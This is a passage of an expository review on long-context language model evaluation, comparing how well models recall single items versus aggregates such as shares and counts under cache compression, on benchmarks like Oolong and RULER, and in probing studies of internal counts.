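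Each record consists of thousands of numbers, so the average of a few records can still contain enough information to tell which words went into it. Averaging in this sense therefore does not turn the items into an aggregate. Petrov and colleagues tested this kind of averaging by asking the model ordinary questions about a passage, and it could often still answer them.

### How gist tokens fail

Deng and colleagues describe three ways in which their compressed models lose information, and each could distort a comparison between items and summaries.

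In one failure, called "lost by the boundary", the model does worse when it starts writing just after a segment has ended, because little or no recent text is then available uncompressed. On school mathematics problems, it scored 32% with 2,048 tokens of context, which put the start of the answer at a boundary, and 49% with 3,072 tokens. If a test happened to put item questions at boundaries and aggregate questions elsewhere, their scores could differ because of position rather than the kind of question.

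In "lost if surprise", details that do not fit the theme of the text disappear first. The researchers inserted a sentence about someone's special food into passages mostly about one subject. At fourfold compression, the model recalled the food about 90% of the time, whether the sentence named that subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At eightfold compression, it recalled the food 50.7% of the time when the sentence named the subject and 35.8% when it named Mr. Tree.

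This kind of loss could make a summary biased as well as less precise. Suppose 70 of 100 hotel reviews are negative and the rest are positive. A compressed memory keeps 50.7% of the negative reviews but only 35.8% of the positive ones, because the positive ones do not fit the prevailing tone. The model would then have about 35 negative and 11 positive reviews, and would estimate that 77% were negative. Deng and colleagues varied the subject of a sentence, not its tone, so whether minority opinions are lost in this way has yet to be tested.

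In "lost along the way", the model finds the right item but cannot finish copying it. When copying a 32-digit identifier, it got the first 8 digits right 77% of the time, the first 16 right 53% of the time and all 32 right 38% of the time. Models with full attention did as well on all 32 digits as on the first 8. Scoring only complete identifiers therefore understates a compressed model's memory for items, while a word-overlap score gives partial credit to a half-right summary.

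### Trimmed caches and the floor under a summarisation score

A key-value cache can also shrink without training. In *eviction*, a program ranks the stored entries after the model has read the text, keeps the most useful ones and deletes the rest. Because the model has already read the whole text with full attention, the remaining entries may contain information about tokens whose entries were deleted.

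*Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (Hwang, Jang et al., 2026) compares several eviction methods on Llama-3.1-8B. One method, SnapKV, keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. When SnapKV removed 90% of the cache, the model retained 43% of its full-cache score on passage retrieval, which requires matching a short description to one of 30 paragraphs, and 73% on summarising government reports from the GovReport dataset.

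These percentages can be compared only after allowing for what each task would score with no useful memory of the text. For passage retrieval, guessing scores about 3.3%. For the summaries, *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) provides a rough estimate. When an eviction method called KVzip kept only 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's cache, passage retrieval fell to 4%, close to guessing. The model still scored 17.4 on QMSum, a test of summaries that answer questions about meetings, compared with 25.3 with the full cache. Across two models and two eviction methods, QMSum scores at this cache size all lay between 16.4 and 18.4, which looks like the range to expect with no useful memory of the text.

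Taking these scores as floors for Hwang and colleagues' results gives a different picture of what survived:

share above the floor = (score − floor)/(full score − floor)

| Task | Full cache | SnapKV, 10% of cache | Share of full score | Estimated floor | Share above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | 91.0 | 39.5 | 43% | 3.3 | 41% |
| GovReport | 33.2 | 24.1 | 73% | 11.4 | 58% |
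| MultiNews (news summaries) | 28.4 | 19.7 | 69% | 7.4 | 59% |
| QMSum | 26.0 | 17.3 | 67% | 17.4 | 0% |

On QMSum, the model may have retained nothing that helped. The question names the topic of the meeting, so even an invented answer would share some words with the reference. On the other two datasets, summary scores still drop less than passage retrieval scores, but the gap is much smaller. It may be smaller still, because a model with almost no cache can produce broken text, and a fluent guess would set a higher floor by sharing more words with the reference. The estimate also combines two studies with somewhat different settings. A better floor would be the same model's score when it summarises each document from its title alone.

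The opposite result also occurs. Wesch and colleagues tested their own eviction method, KV², on Llama-3.1-8B. With 5% of the cache, the passage retrieval score was 98.0, compared with 99.5 for the full cache, but the GovReport summarisation score fell from 35.1 to 27.5. A few distinctive entries may be enough to recognise one paragraph, whereas a good summary of a long report has to cover many separate points.

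### Aggregates with exact answers

RULER, a set of artificial tests for long contexts, includes aggregate questions that do not depend on word overlap. In one, the model has to name the most frequent words in a text. In another, it has to name ten common words scattered among many rarer ones. Wesch and colleagues ran these tests and several needle tests on Qwen3-8B, with contexts of 16,000 tokens and the KV² method:

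| Task | Full cache | 10% | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one planted item in ordinary prose | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 96.8 |
| Find one item among many of the same form | 100 | 40.6 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Name the most frequent words | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| Name ten common words | 83.0 | 80.2 | 69.2 | 23.5 |

With 2% of the cache, the model could not find any of the items that had many lookalikes, but it named the most frequent words as accurately as before. Both scores count exact answers from the same model with the same cache size. This is much clearer evidence that aggregate information survives than any of the summarisation scores.

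The model could have answered from a small surviving sample of the text, without holding a summary of the whole. Word frequencies in this test fall off steeply, so the top few words would stand out even in a small sample. The ten words in the common-words task are harder to find that way. With RULER's usual settings, each of them appears 30 times and each rarer word three times, so a random 2% of the text would contain a given common word 0.6 times on average. The score collapsed on this task, as it would if the model were estimating from a few surviving items.

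But the sample may be larger than 2%, because each attention head keeps its own selection of entries, and together they may cover much more of the text. The model could also have worked out the frequent words before the eviction. Wesch and colleagues added the final question after the eviction, but the text the model read first included the task instructions, so the surviving entries could already have contained a summary with the answer. Revealing the task only after the eviction would test this.

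Comparing two eviction methods gives stronger evidence that items and aggregates depend on different parts of the cache. KVzip keeps the entries that the model needs to reproduce the whole text, while KV² bases its choice on a small selection of distinctive tokens. With 5% of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored:

| Task | KVzip | KV² |
|---|---|---|
| Find one item among many of the same form | 66.4 | 8.0 |
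| Name ten common words | 1.2 | 48.3 |
| Name the most frequent words | 47.5 | 77.5 |
| Find all the values planted for one key | 39.7 | 98.4 |

The first two rows show a crossover, which the amount of surviving memory alone cannot explain. Qwen3-8B showed the same crossover with 10% of its cache. The cache entries that help a model pick out one item among similar ones evidently differ from those that help it name common words.

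However, the last row also tests single items, and KV² was far ahead there, so the two methods do not divide neatly into one that keeps items and one that keeps aggregates. Neither method was better on every aggregate task, either. With 10% of the cache, KVzip was slightly better than KV² on GovReport (32.1 against 30.5) but much worse at naming the common words (27.0 against 74.1).

### Compression that keeps the items

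Eviction stores some tokens exactly and deletes the others. Khalaf and colleagues' AnchorKV uses its space differently and keeps every token in the cache, though most only approximately. It stores a small number of tokens exactly, as *anchors*, and represents each of the others as a scaled copy of the most similar anchor. It uses the remaining space for coarse corrections to the tokens whose errors would most change the output of attention.

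Khalaf and colleagues hid a 64-digit number in long essays and had Llama-3.1-8B find it with a cache a fifth of the normal size. The model succeeded 94% of the time with AnchorKV and 18% with the best eviction method, compared with 99% with the full cache. The compressed caches were the same size in bytes, so eviction lost the number because it deleted tokens, not because of the cache's size.

When only a twentieth of the cache was kept, eviction lost aggregate information as well as specific items. On the common-words task, the best eviction method retained about 11% of the full-cache score and AnchorKV 78%. When the model had to find an identifier among many others, the best eviction method retained about 15% and AnchorKV about 60%.

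Khalaf and colleagues also compared each attention head's output after compression with its output under the full cache. They counted how often the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.9, a sign that compression had changed the output substantially. With the best eviction method, this happened in 8.4% of cases on a simple needle test and 24% on the frequent-words task. With AnchorKV it was 0.3% or less on both. The comparison between tasks is not quite even, because the needle test used repetitive filler text, which is easy to preserve. But a head that blends many tokens loses part of its input with each deletion, while a head that looks up one item is unaffected as long as that item survives. An aggregate that takes only a few bits to store can therefore be vulnerable to deletion if the model computes it from the items when the question arrives.

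## How accurately models summarise long inputs compared with finding single facts

In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, models with a full key-value cache were usually good at finding single facts and much worse at exact totals. This is the opposite of being able to report aggregate properties but not recall specific items. Models do better when they only need to estimate a rough share, although the best test of this used short inputs.

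### Estimating shares from 50 comments

In *Beyond Facts*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026) asked models a question very close to the hotel manager's. Their benchmark, Text2DistBench, uses YouTube comments on ten films and ten pieces of music released between July and October 2025. The models' training data ended before then, so the models had to get the public's reaction from the comments or guess.

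For each title, a model received 50 comments and some background, such as the cast and plot of a film. Three other language models had already labelled each comment as positive or negative and assigned it one of four topics (for films, these were acting, story, visuals and sound). The majority label counted as correct, and human annotators agreed with 95% of these labels.

Each of the 540 questions asked for a percentage breakdown, the most frequent category or the second most frequent. Some were about simple shares, such as the percentage of positive comments. Others were about a subgroup, such as the percentage of comments about acting that were positive. The rest were about the joint distribution, which is the share of comments with each combination of topic and sentiment, such as "positive about the story".

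Guo and colleagues scored a percentage breakdown by how far it was from the true one:

score = 1 − ½ Σₖ |*p̂*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

Here *p*ₖ is the true share of category *k* and *p̂*ₖ is the model's answer. If 70% of comments are positive and 30% are negative, and the model answers 60% and 40%, each figure is off by 10 points. The errors total 20 points, and the score is 1 minus half of that, or 0.90.

| Model | Simple shares | Shares within a subgroup | Joint distribution |
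|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.930 | 0.865 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.701 | 0.747 | 0.619 |
| Equal share for every category | 0.651 | 0.594 | 0.485 |

The last row shows the score a model would get by giving every category the same share. GPT-5.1 closed 80% of the gap between that score and a perfect one on simple shares, 67% on subgroups and 70% on joint distributions. Joint distributions therefore weren't necessarily harder for it than subgroups, even though its raw score on them was lower. A subgroup may contain only a few comments, so misreading one can change the answer a lot.

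Someone could average 0.930 by reading a fairly small random sample of the comments. Suppose a question has two categories and the true split is 70/30. A score of 0.930 then corresponds to an average error of 7 percentage points. The average size of a random error is about 0.8 times its standard error, so the standard error would be just under 9 points. By the sampling formula, reading 18 of the 50 comments at random and reporting their split would give an error of this size. Matching Llama-3.3-70B's 0.855 would take only about six comments.

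The number of comments needed for a score of 0.930 depends on how they are split. Nine would be enough for a 90/10 split, but a question with four topics at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would need about 32. The published average combines two-way and four-way questions, so it does not correspond to a single sample size. Mistakes in the reference labels also lower the scores of models that read the comments correctly.

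Guo and colleagues did not test whether the models could recall individual comments, so it is unclear which sample size GPT-5.1's score should be compared with. If GPT-5.1 could have reported the sentiment of most of the 50 comments, which seems likely for such a short input, it estimated the shares less accurately than it would have by counting those comments. The result shows that models can estimate shares, but not that they can do so when they cannot recall individual comments.

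Some of the accuracy comes from prior guesses. When Guo and colleagues removed the comments and left only the background, every model still did better than the random baselines. Adding the comments improved most results. A model's accuracy on a question without the comments only weakly predicted its accuracy with them, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.26 for percentage breakdowns. A model could produce this pattern by starting from a guess and correcting it after a few comments, or by using all the comments.

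The models were also better at naming the most frequent category when it had a large lead. GPT-5.1 named it correctly in 86% of questions about simple shares and 78% of those about joint distributions. Its accuracy dropped to 56% for the second most frequent combination of topic and sentiment, compared with about 13% for guessing. Errors in order are most likely when two categories are close, whether a model estimates from a small sample or counts every comment but misreads some.

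### Exact answers about thousands of items

Oolong, the benchmark by Bertsch and colleagues that randomises the mix of labels in each input, is much harder. Its synthetic part combines short texts such as app reviews, news headlines and text messages into inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Each text has a date and a user number. Bertsch and colleagues removed texts that two modest models both misclassified, so that nearly every remaining text would be easy to classify on its own.

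The questions do not give the labels, so a model has to classify the texts as it reads. Some questions ask how many texts have a certain label or which label is most common. Others concern only the texts by certain users, or ask how the mix of labels changed after a certain date. The scores in late 2025, in percent, were:

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.56 | 84.45 | 76.12 | 61.24 | 46.36 |
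| o3 | 86.80 | 79.52 | 63.23 | 44.86 | 37.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.43 | 62.75 | 55.67 | 50.04 | 48.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.13 | 69.84 | 56.83 | 36.56 | 25.06 |

Part of Gemini's fall is unrelated to its ability to summarise. It increasingly ran out of output tokens while reasoning, and when this happened Google's interface returned no text and the answer scored zero. A filter against reciting training data also blocked some answers, because some of the texts, such as film reviews, are widely copied on the web.

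Errors in classifying individual texts could also accumulate over a long input. To check this, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to every text, so the models only had to find the relevant texts and add up their labels. Scores for GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. The main difficulty was therefore finding the relevant texts and combining their labels, rather than classifying each text.

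### How scoring changes the picture

Some of the decline with length comes from the way Oolong scores numerical answers. Each earns 0.75 raised to the power of its error, measured in items rather than as a percentage. An app review in the benchmark averages 49 tokens, so an 8,000-token input holds roughly 160 reviews and a 128,000-token input holds roughly 2,500. A model whose counts were always off by 1% of the reviews would score about 0.63 on the shorter input and almost nothing on the longer one.

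The same answer can look excellent on one benchmark and hopeless on the other:

| Truth | Model's answer | Score as a share (Text2DistBench) | Score as a count (Oolong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 positive | 32 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| 1,750 of 2,500 positive | 1,725 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The model's estimate of the share is more accurate in the second row than in the first, but it scores almost zero under Oolong's rule. GPT-5.1's typical error of 7 percentage points on a two-way split of 50 comments would also score only about 0.37 under that rule. The gap between the two benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models get worse at estimating aggregate properties as texts get longer.

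Scoring cannot explain the whole decline, because many Oolong answers are labels, dates or comparisons, which are either right or wrong at any length. These questions differ in how much of the text they require. If 60% of 2,500 reviews were negative, someone who read 101 at random would find a negative majority about 98% of the time. Finding the month in which negative reviews first outnumbered positive ones would require much more careful reading. The models did worst on questions about dates and periods.

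An attention head that averages over many items should still track the proportion with a given property fairly accurately as the text grows, but lose the exact count. The average Oolong score cannot test this because it combines counts with other kinds of answers. Rescoring the numerical answers as percentages of the number of texts would show whether the models' estimates became worse or only their exact counts.

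Oolong also has a part based on transcripts of a show in which people play the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*, with questions such as how many dice rolls an episode contained. Fans of the show had already compiled the correct figures. GPT-5 scored 59% on one episode of about 55,000 tokens and 37% on three episodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not run out of tokens here, scored 60% and 48%. So the difficulty with totals also occurs in natural conversation, which a program cannot easily split into separate items.

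### The same models on needle tests

GPT-5 did much better at finding specific passages. In a test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a model reads a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for similar pieces of writing, such as poems on the same subject. The model then has to reproduce one of them, such as the second poem. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, GPT-5 scored 0.952 on the version with two such passages and up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 46% on Oolong at 128,000 tokens.

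Two different tests with different scoring rules are a poor basis for comparing abilities, but the way scores change with length is more informative. In Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, the later model GPT-5.4 received the full text of both Oolong and RULER problems at six lengths. Eight of RULER's 13 tasks are needle tests. Four of the lengths show the trend:

| Test | 10K tokens | 40K | 160K | 320K |
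|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, GPT-5.4 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.929 | 0.954 |
| Oolong, GPT-5.4 | 0.718 | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.479 |
| Oolong, guessing | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.191 | 0.161 |

Each Oolong score is based on only 30 questions, so it could easily be off by 9 points. But GPT-5.4's Oolong scores fell at nearly every increase in input length. Its RULER scores hardly changed, so length alone did not stop the model from using the text.

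The RULER average also shows that not all aggregates are hard, because it includes two word-frequency tasks. At 320,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's combined score on all 13 tasks was 0.6 of a task below the maximum. Even if it lost all of those points on the two word-frequency tasks, it would still have averaged 70% on them. However, neither task requires a model to say how often the words occur.

GPT-5.4 could still find items as texts grew, but it became worse at answering Oolong's questions. Even combined with evidence of models that lose items and keep summaries, this does not establish a double dissociation, because the two patterns come from different models and different kinds of aggregate. A compressed memory can retain the most frequent words, and a model with a full cache can fail to produce an exact count, without either having a separate system for summaries. Exact totals may be harder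 to produce than single items or the most frequent words.

### Finding one match or checking for all of them

A model can pass a needle test while ignoring nearly everything except the needle, but it needs every relevant item to compute a total. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, tested these demands separately while keeping the text and the answer the same. They gave models about 128,000 tokens of random letter strings as words and asked them to find five consecutive words that met certain conditions, such as containing particular letters.

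One version of the question asked for any such run and another asked for all of them. Each text contained only one such run, so both versions had the same correct answer, but most models did much worse when asked for all. In the main tests, the models could write at most 16,000 tokens, about an eighth of the input's length, so they could not check every word in writing.

Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and did much better when it had to find all the runs. The wording of the question may have led it to search more carefully. For the other models, the result suggests that some of the difficulty with totals begins before any addition. A model may be able to find a negative review but be unable to tell whether it has found them all.

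### How far retrieval had improved by late 2026

Model performance at finding single facts has changed quickly. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared models on a harder version of MRCR with eight similar passages. At or near a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. All three could accept inputs of this length, so context size was a poor predictor of how well a model could find something in its context.

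Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported much higher scores on the eight-passage test for GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Model | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra could therefore reproduce the right passage from several similar ones almost every time, even in inputs of up to a million tokens. The hotel manager's file has only 8,000 tokens, so a model this good should rarely fail to quote review 43. The ability to summarise items without recalling them is now more likely to appear in smaller models, in compressed memories or after older text has been removed from the context. Cheaper models still lag. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Luna, a budget model, scored 41.3% on MRCR, compared with 91.5% for Sol.

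OpenAI's long-context results for GPT-6 Astra contain only these two retrieval scores, so they do not show whether the model improved as much at computing totals. It may not have, since GPT-5.4 answered only about half of Oolong correctly at lengths where its RULER scores were nearly perfect.

GraphWalks, another current test, falls between finding one item and summarising all of them. The input is a long list of connections between points, and the model may have to name every point that leads directly to a given one, or follow the connections outwards in a *breadth-first search*. Agentpedia gives results for two Anthropic models from a June 2026 report on their abilities. The score, F1, penalises both missing and wrongly included points:

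| Task | Length | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow connections outwards | 256K | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Follow connections outwards | 1M | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Name the points leading to one point | 1M | 83.3 | 97.5 |

The last row contrasts with the results of Jain and Velingker: Mythos 5 had to collect every matching connection from about a million tokens, and it missed very little. Recent models can therefore collect nearly all the matches in a long input, at least when all the matches name the same point. In Oolong, a model also has to judge what each text means and may have to combine hundreds of such judgements.

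### Direct answers and written tallies

Most of these scores do not measure what a model can tell about a text without reasoning in writing. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 became more accurate as they raised its reasoning effort from low to medium, especially on joint distributions. Raising it further helped little and sometimes made the results slightly worse. The model may therefore have reached its score of 0.930 by partly tallying the items rather than by forming an overall impression.

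A written tally also takes up room, since even ten tokens of notes on each of 2,500 reviews would total 25,000 tokens. On Oolong, more reasoning effort helped GPT-5-nano with shorter inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the model labelled every text when it had room and otherwise had to use a different method.

DeepSeek-R1 scored between 12% and 14% on Oolong's synthetic part at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, below the score for guessing. In a sample of 2,400 of its reasoning texts, 60% gave no answer and 64% ended mid-sentence. The model apparently ran out of tokens because it did not adjust its method and tried to label every text before deciding which ones mattered. Its low score is therefore almost no evidence of whether it had a rough idea of the answer.

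Dividing the work can help models summarise long inputs. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists three results for GPT-5 on 199 Oolong questions with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. The model scored 59.2% when it received the full text, 64.4% when it could call itself on parts of the text, and 71.8% when it worked as a coding agent, which can write and run programs. With only 199 questions, the gain from 59.2% to 64.4% could be chance, but the gain from 59.2% to 71.8% probably is not.

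Sandlund trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to divide texts in this way. Each copy of the model could hold at most 8,000 tokens. When a task did not depend on the order of the text, the model repeatedly split the document in half and passed the halves to new copies of itself. The last copies each read a short piece and reported a result, and the copies above them combined the results. At 320,000 tokens, this system scored 0.470 on Oolong, almost the same as GPT-5.4 with the whole text in its context (0.479).

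Its RULER results show that a written procedure can also keep items and lose an aggregate:

| Task | 10K tokens | 40K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle tests (eight tasks) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Name the most frequent words | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Name ten common words | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Sandlund attributes the drop in the last row to the way the model combined results, which discarded information at each step. For example, if each copy passed on only a shortlist of the most common words in its piece, a word that was fairly common everywhere could be left off many of the shortlists. Very frequent words are kept because they appear on nearly every shortlist. A needle does not have this problem, because the copy that finds it can pass it on whole. Each task had only five questions at each length, but a drop from 1.00 to 0.18 is too large to be chance.

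If the model writes a label for every review and then counts them, the hotel manager can check the labels and the addition. A direct answer of "about 70" may be close enough for a staffing decision, but it leaves the manager no intermediate work to check.

### Listing every item is still item-level recall

Some benchmarks that appear to compare items with summaries compare two kinds of item-level recall. Hamonangan (2026), in *SRRM*, gave three small Qwen2.5 models between 10 and 100 invented facts about people, such as their hair colour or wifi password. In the "retrieval" test, the model answered one question about each fact. In the "global reconstruction" test, it had to list all the facts in a single answer. With 100 facts, the results were:

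| Model size | Facts correct when asked one by one | Facts correct in a full list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 40% | 4% |
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 65% | 2% |

The 3-billion-parameter model listed two facts correctly but could answer questions about 65, so most of the facts missing from its list were still accessible. Hamonangan interprets the gap as a difference between retrieving single facts and preserving the information as a whole, but a complete list is not an aggregate such as a share, a total or a theme. The comparison is closer to Sperling's letter experiment, in which people could report far more in response to a specific cue than when they tried to write down everything.

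A model can also fail at producing a long list for reasons unrelated to memory, such as stopping early, repeating itself or using a format the scoring program doesn't expect. Hamonangan's program compared the list line by line with the facts and gave no partial credit. Adding an aggregate question about the same facts, such as how many people had brown hair, would have tested both abilities.

Novels provide longer and more natural material for such a test, but they make it harder to rule out guesses based on prior knowledge. Bertsch and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark, TLDM (*Too long, didn't model*), in which models answer questions about where characters are and how much time has passed in a story. The novels are in the public domain, and models have probably seen online discussions of them in training. A model might therefore answer a question about the whole story correctly by drawing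 on a plot summary from its training data, even if it had failed to keep track of the text in its context.

### Proportions in images

A model can also estimate a proportion in an image without separating the objects. Suppose a picture contains 70 red dots and 30 blue dots of equal size. Red then makes up 70% of the dots' area, so a model could answer "70%" from the overall amount of each colour. If the blue dots are twice as wide, each covers four times the area, and only 37% of the coloured area is red. A model that still answers about 70% must be using something closer to the number of dots. Testers should also ask for the colour of the dot at a given position, and score the proportion separately from the exact count, as with reviews.

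## Information that is held inside the model but missing from its answer

A model that gives a wrong total may never have formed the right one, or it may have formed it and then given a different answer. Benchmark scores cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers have looked for missing items and totals in models' internal activity. They can often read a count from inside a model that answers wrongly, but showing that the model could have used that count is much harder.

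### What a successful probe shows

To train a probe for the hotel manager's question, a researcher could collect 1,000 files with different shares of negative reviews, run the model on each, and record the last token's representation at one layer. If *h* is this list of numbers, the simplest probe is a weighted sum:

estimated share = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the estimates come close to the true shares. The researcher must then test the probe on new files, because a probe trained on a representation with thousands of numbers can fit a few dozen examples perfectly by chance.

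A probe can also succeed by reading something correlated with the quantity. In a list of identical words, the count rises with the length of the prompt, so a probe that reads the last token's position will seem to read the count. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) found that probes on the same layer of the models it examined could read both a running count and that count divided by the position. A probe that reads a total therefore does not show that the model stores a total rather than an average.

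Many studies measure a probe's success by *R²*, the share of the variation in the true counts that its estimates explain:

*R²* = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the true counts)

A probe can have a very high *R²* and still often get the exact number wrong. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports an *R²* of 0.997 for a probe of entity counts in Qwen3-8B. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 100, their variance would be 833, and this *R²* would correspond to a typical error of about 1.6. The probe's estimates would be close, but it would give the exact number only about a quarter of the time.

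Finally, a model may not use information that a probe can read. *RepProbe* (2026), a test of how well video models count repeated actions, argues that a linear probe on the last layer avoids this problem because the model's output layer also computes weighted sums of that representation, so any count the probe can read is available to it. But the probe's weights are fitted to the counting task, while the output layer's are fixed. If the output layer's weights give no weight to the direction *w*, the count cannot affect the answer. The probes in *RepProbe* were also far from exact, with average errors of about 2.5 and 3 on counts from 1 to 20. Always answering 10 would give an average error of 5 if all the counts were equally common.

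### Locating an item without reporting it

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* that a model can locate an item and still fail to report it. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and a Gemma model on two tasks. In one, the context contained 100 pairs of random 128-bit identifiers, and the model had to give the second identifier of a pair when shown the first. In the other, it had to answer a question using one of 30 documents. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict, from that layer's representation of the prompt's last token, which pair or document contained the answer.

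On the identifier task, the classifier for the best layer was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong identifier or replied that the information was missing. On the document task, the best classifier also beat the model's own answers, wherever the right document appeared in the input. Lu and colleagues call this pattern "know but don't tell". Items in the middle of the input took more layers to locate. With 30 to 50 documents, the model's answers were less accurate for positions where the classifiers did best at a later layer.

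However, the classifier recovers only the item's position, not its content. Picking one of 100 pairs takes about 6.6 bits of information, while reproducing the identifier takes 128. The result shows that a model can complete the first step of a lookup, locating the item, and still fail to reproduce it.

Gollapudi and colleagues similarly found that attention heads in BlockSearch sometimes ranked the right document first when the model named a wrong one.

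A review that the model can locate but not quote might still contribute to its estimate of the share of reviews that are negative. Neither study shows this, because in both the question was about one particular item, which the model located. To answer the manager's question about the share, the model would have to draw on all 100 reviews at once.

### How far models can count identical items

Dai and Fan (2026) ran the largest study of totals, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They gave 205 models strings such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter occurred. They increased the length step by step and counted only exact answers as correct. A model's *counting capacity* is the length at which exact answers stop being the majority. They estimated it by fitting one success rate above 50% to shorter strings and another below 50% to longer ones, so that an isolated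 early mistake does not determine the estimate.

Every model with a measured limit eventually lost count. The median limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. A string of 627 items is under 2,000 characters. Newer models are not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 items, but Opus 4.7 reached only about 160. The catalogue dates from about August 2026, so it does not cover later models.

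Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% while the string grew by about a tenth of the model's limit. A gradually growing error cannot easily explain such an abrupt drop. If the errors followed a bell curve, their typical size would have to grow fivefold, from about 0.4 items to 2, over that increase in length.

Many of the wrong answers were round numbers that had little to do with the true count. Others were off by a fixed amount, such as 50 or 100. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors in one test, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. Its last digit was usually right. A model with only a rough estimate of the total would lose the last digit first, so this model seems to have kept part of an exact count and lost a block of 100. Asking for the number in words or as separate digits did not remove the error. Since the model reasons before it answers, the error could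 have occurred in its reasoning.

Reasoning did not help most models. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They explain this by arguing that a written subtotal is useless if the model cannot tell which item it had reached. Hotel reviews differ from one another, so a model can tie a note to each one. The result therefore does not suggest that written tallies would fail for hotel reviews.

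The reasoning texts also show that models can give a correct total without a visible count. One model, given 198 items, stopped counting at 93 and then settled on 198. Of 80 correct answers beyond models' limits, 30 came with reasoning that contained no item-by-item count. These texts may be incomplete, because some companies publish only a summary of a model's reasoning.

Copying works at greater lengths than counting. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the string instead of counting it:

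| Model | Longest exact counting | Longest exact copying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 items | 420 items |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 items | 448 items |

Beyond these lengths, Gemini left out blocks of 50 to 200 items, and Claude duplicated material. Claude Sonnet 5 could reproduce a string about five times as long as the longest one it could count. Copying does not require stating a total, but it is not a pure test of item-level recall because the model still has to stop at the right place.

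### What remains readable past the limit

Dai and Fan then trained probes on six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. They placed the probes at four depths, from about a quarter of the way through the network to the last layer. For strings within a model's limit, rounding the best probe's estimate gave the exact count 69 to 96% of the time. This accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer.

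They next applied the same probes to strings somewhat longer than the limit. In the earliest layer, the estimate still rose as the string grew, by 0.3 to 0.5 for each added item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. In the last layer, the estimate fell in all six models.

But the researchers had trained these probes only on shorter strings. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, found that a probe that read list lengths of 3 to 15 almost perfectly did not work outside that range. Some of the change past the limit may therefore occur because the probe does not work on longer strings. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports a different result for image models, in which the number of stones on a Go board stays readable well beyond the range on which the models were trained.

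In Dai and Fan's models, no probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time past the limit. The models therefore held no exact total that a better final step could have reported. At most, their early layers retained a rough estimate of the string's length.

In a variation closer to counting negative reviews among positive ones, the model had to count only a target item in a string that mixed it with others. The six models answered correctly 10 to 48% of the time, although the counts were well within their limits for identical items. The probes could recover the target count and the total length separately. Their estimates of the target count were within one of the correct number in 43 to 86% of cases, which was better than the model's own answers for four of the six models. The probes gave the exact count more often than the model did for only three.

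A share is the count divided by the length, and both were at least roughly readable. Dai and Fan asked only for the count. It would be useful to know whether the same models could have given the share more accurately.

### Changing the count inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model uses the count that a probe reads by changing that count and checking whether the answer changes. Dai and Fan first did this at the last token of the prompt. For example, if the string contains 20 items, they can add enough of the readable direction *w* to make the probe read 40. If the model took its answer from that direction, it should then answer 40. In nearly every case the answer stayed the same, even though the changes were large.

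They then replaced the token's entire last-layer representation with one from a string of a different length. This time, each model began its answer with the other string's count in all 20 trials, even when they reset the readable direction to its original value. The answer therefore depended on other parts of the representation, and the count that the probe reads at this token appears to be a by-product. Those other parts also carry the answer when a model copies a number or looks one up.

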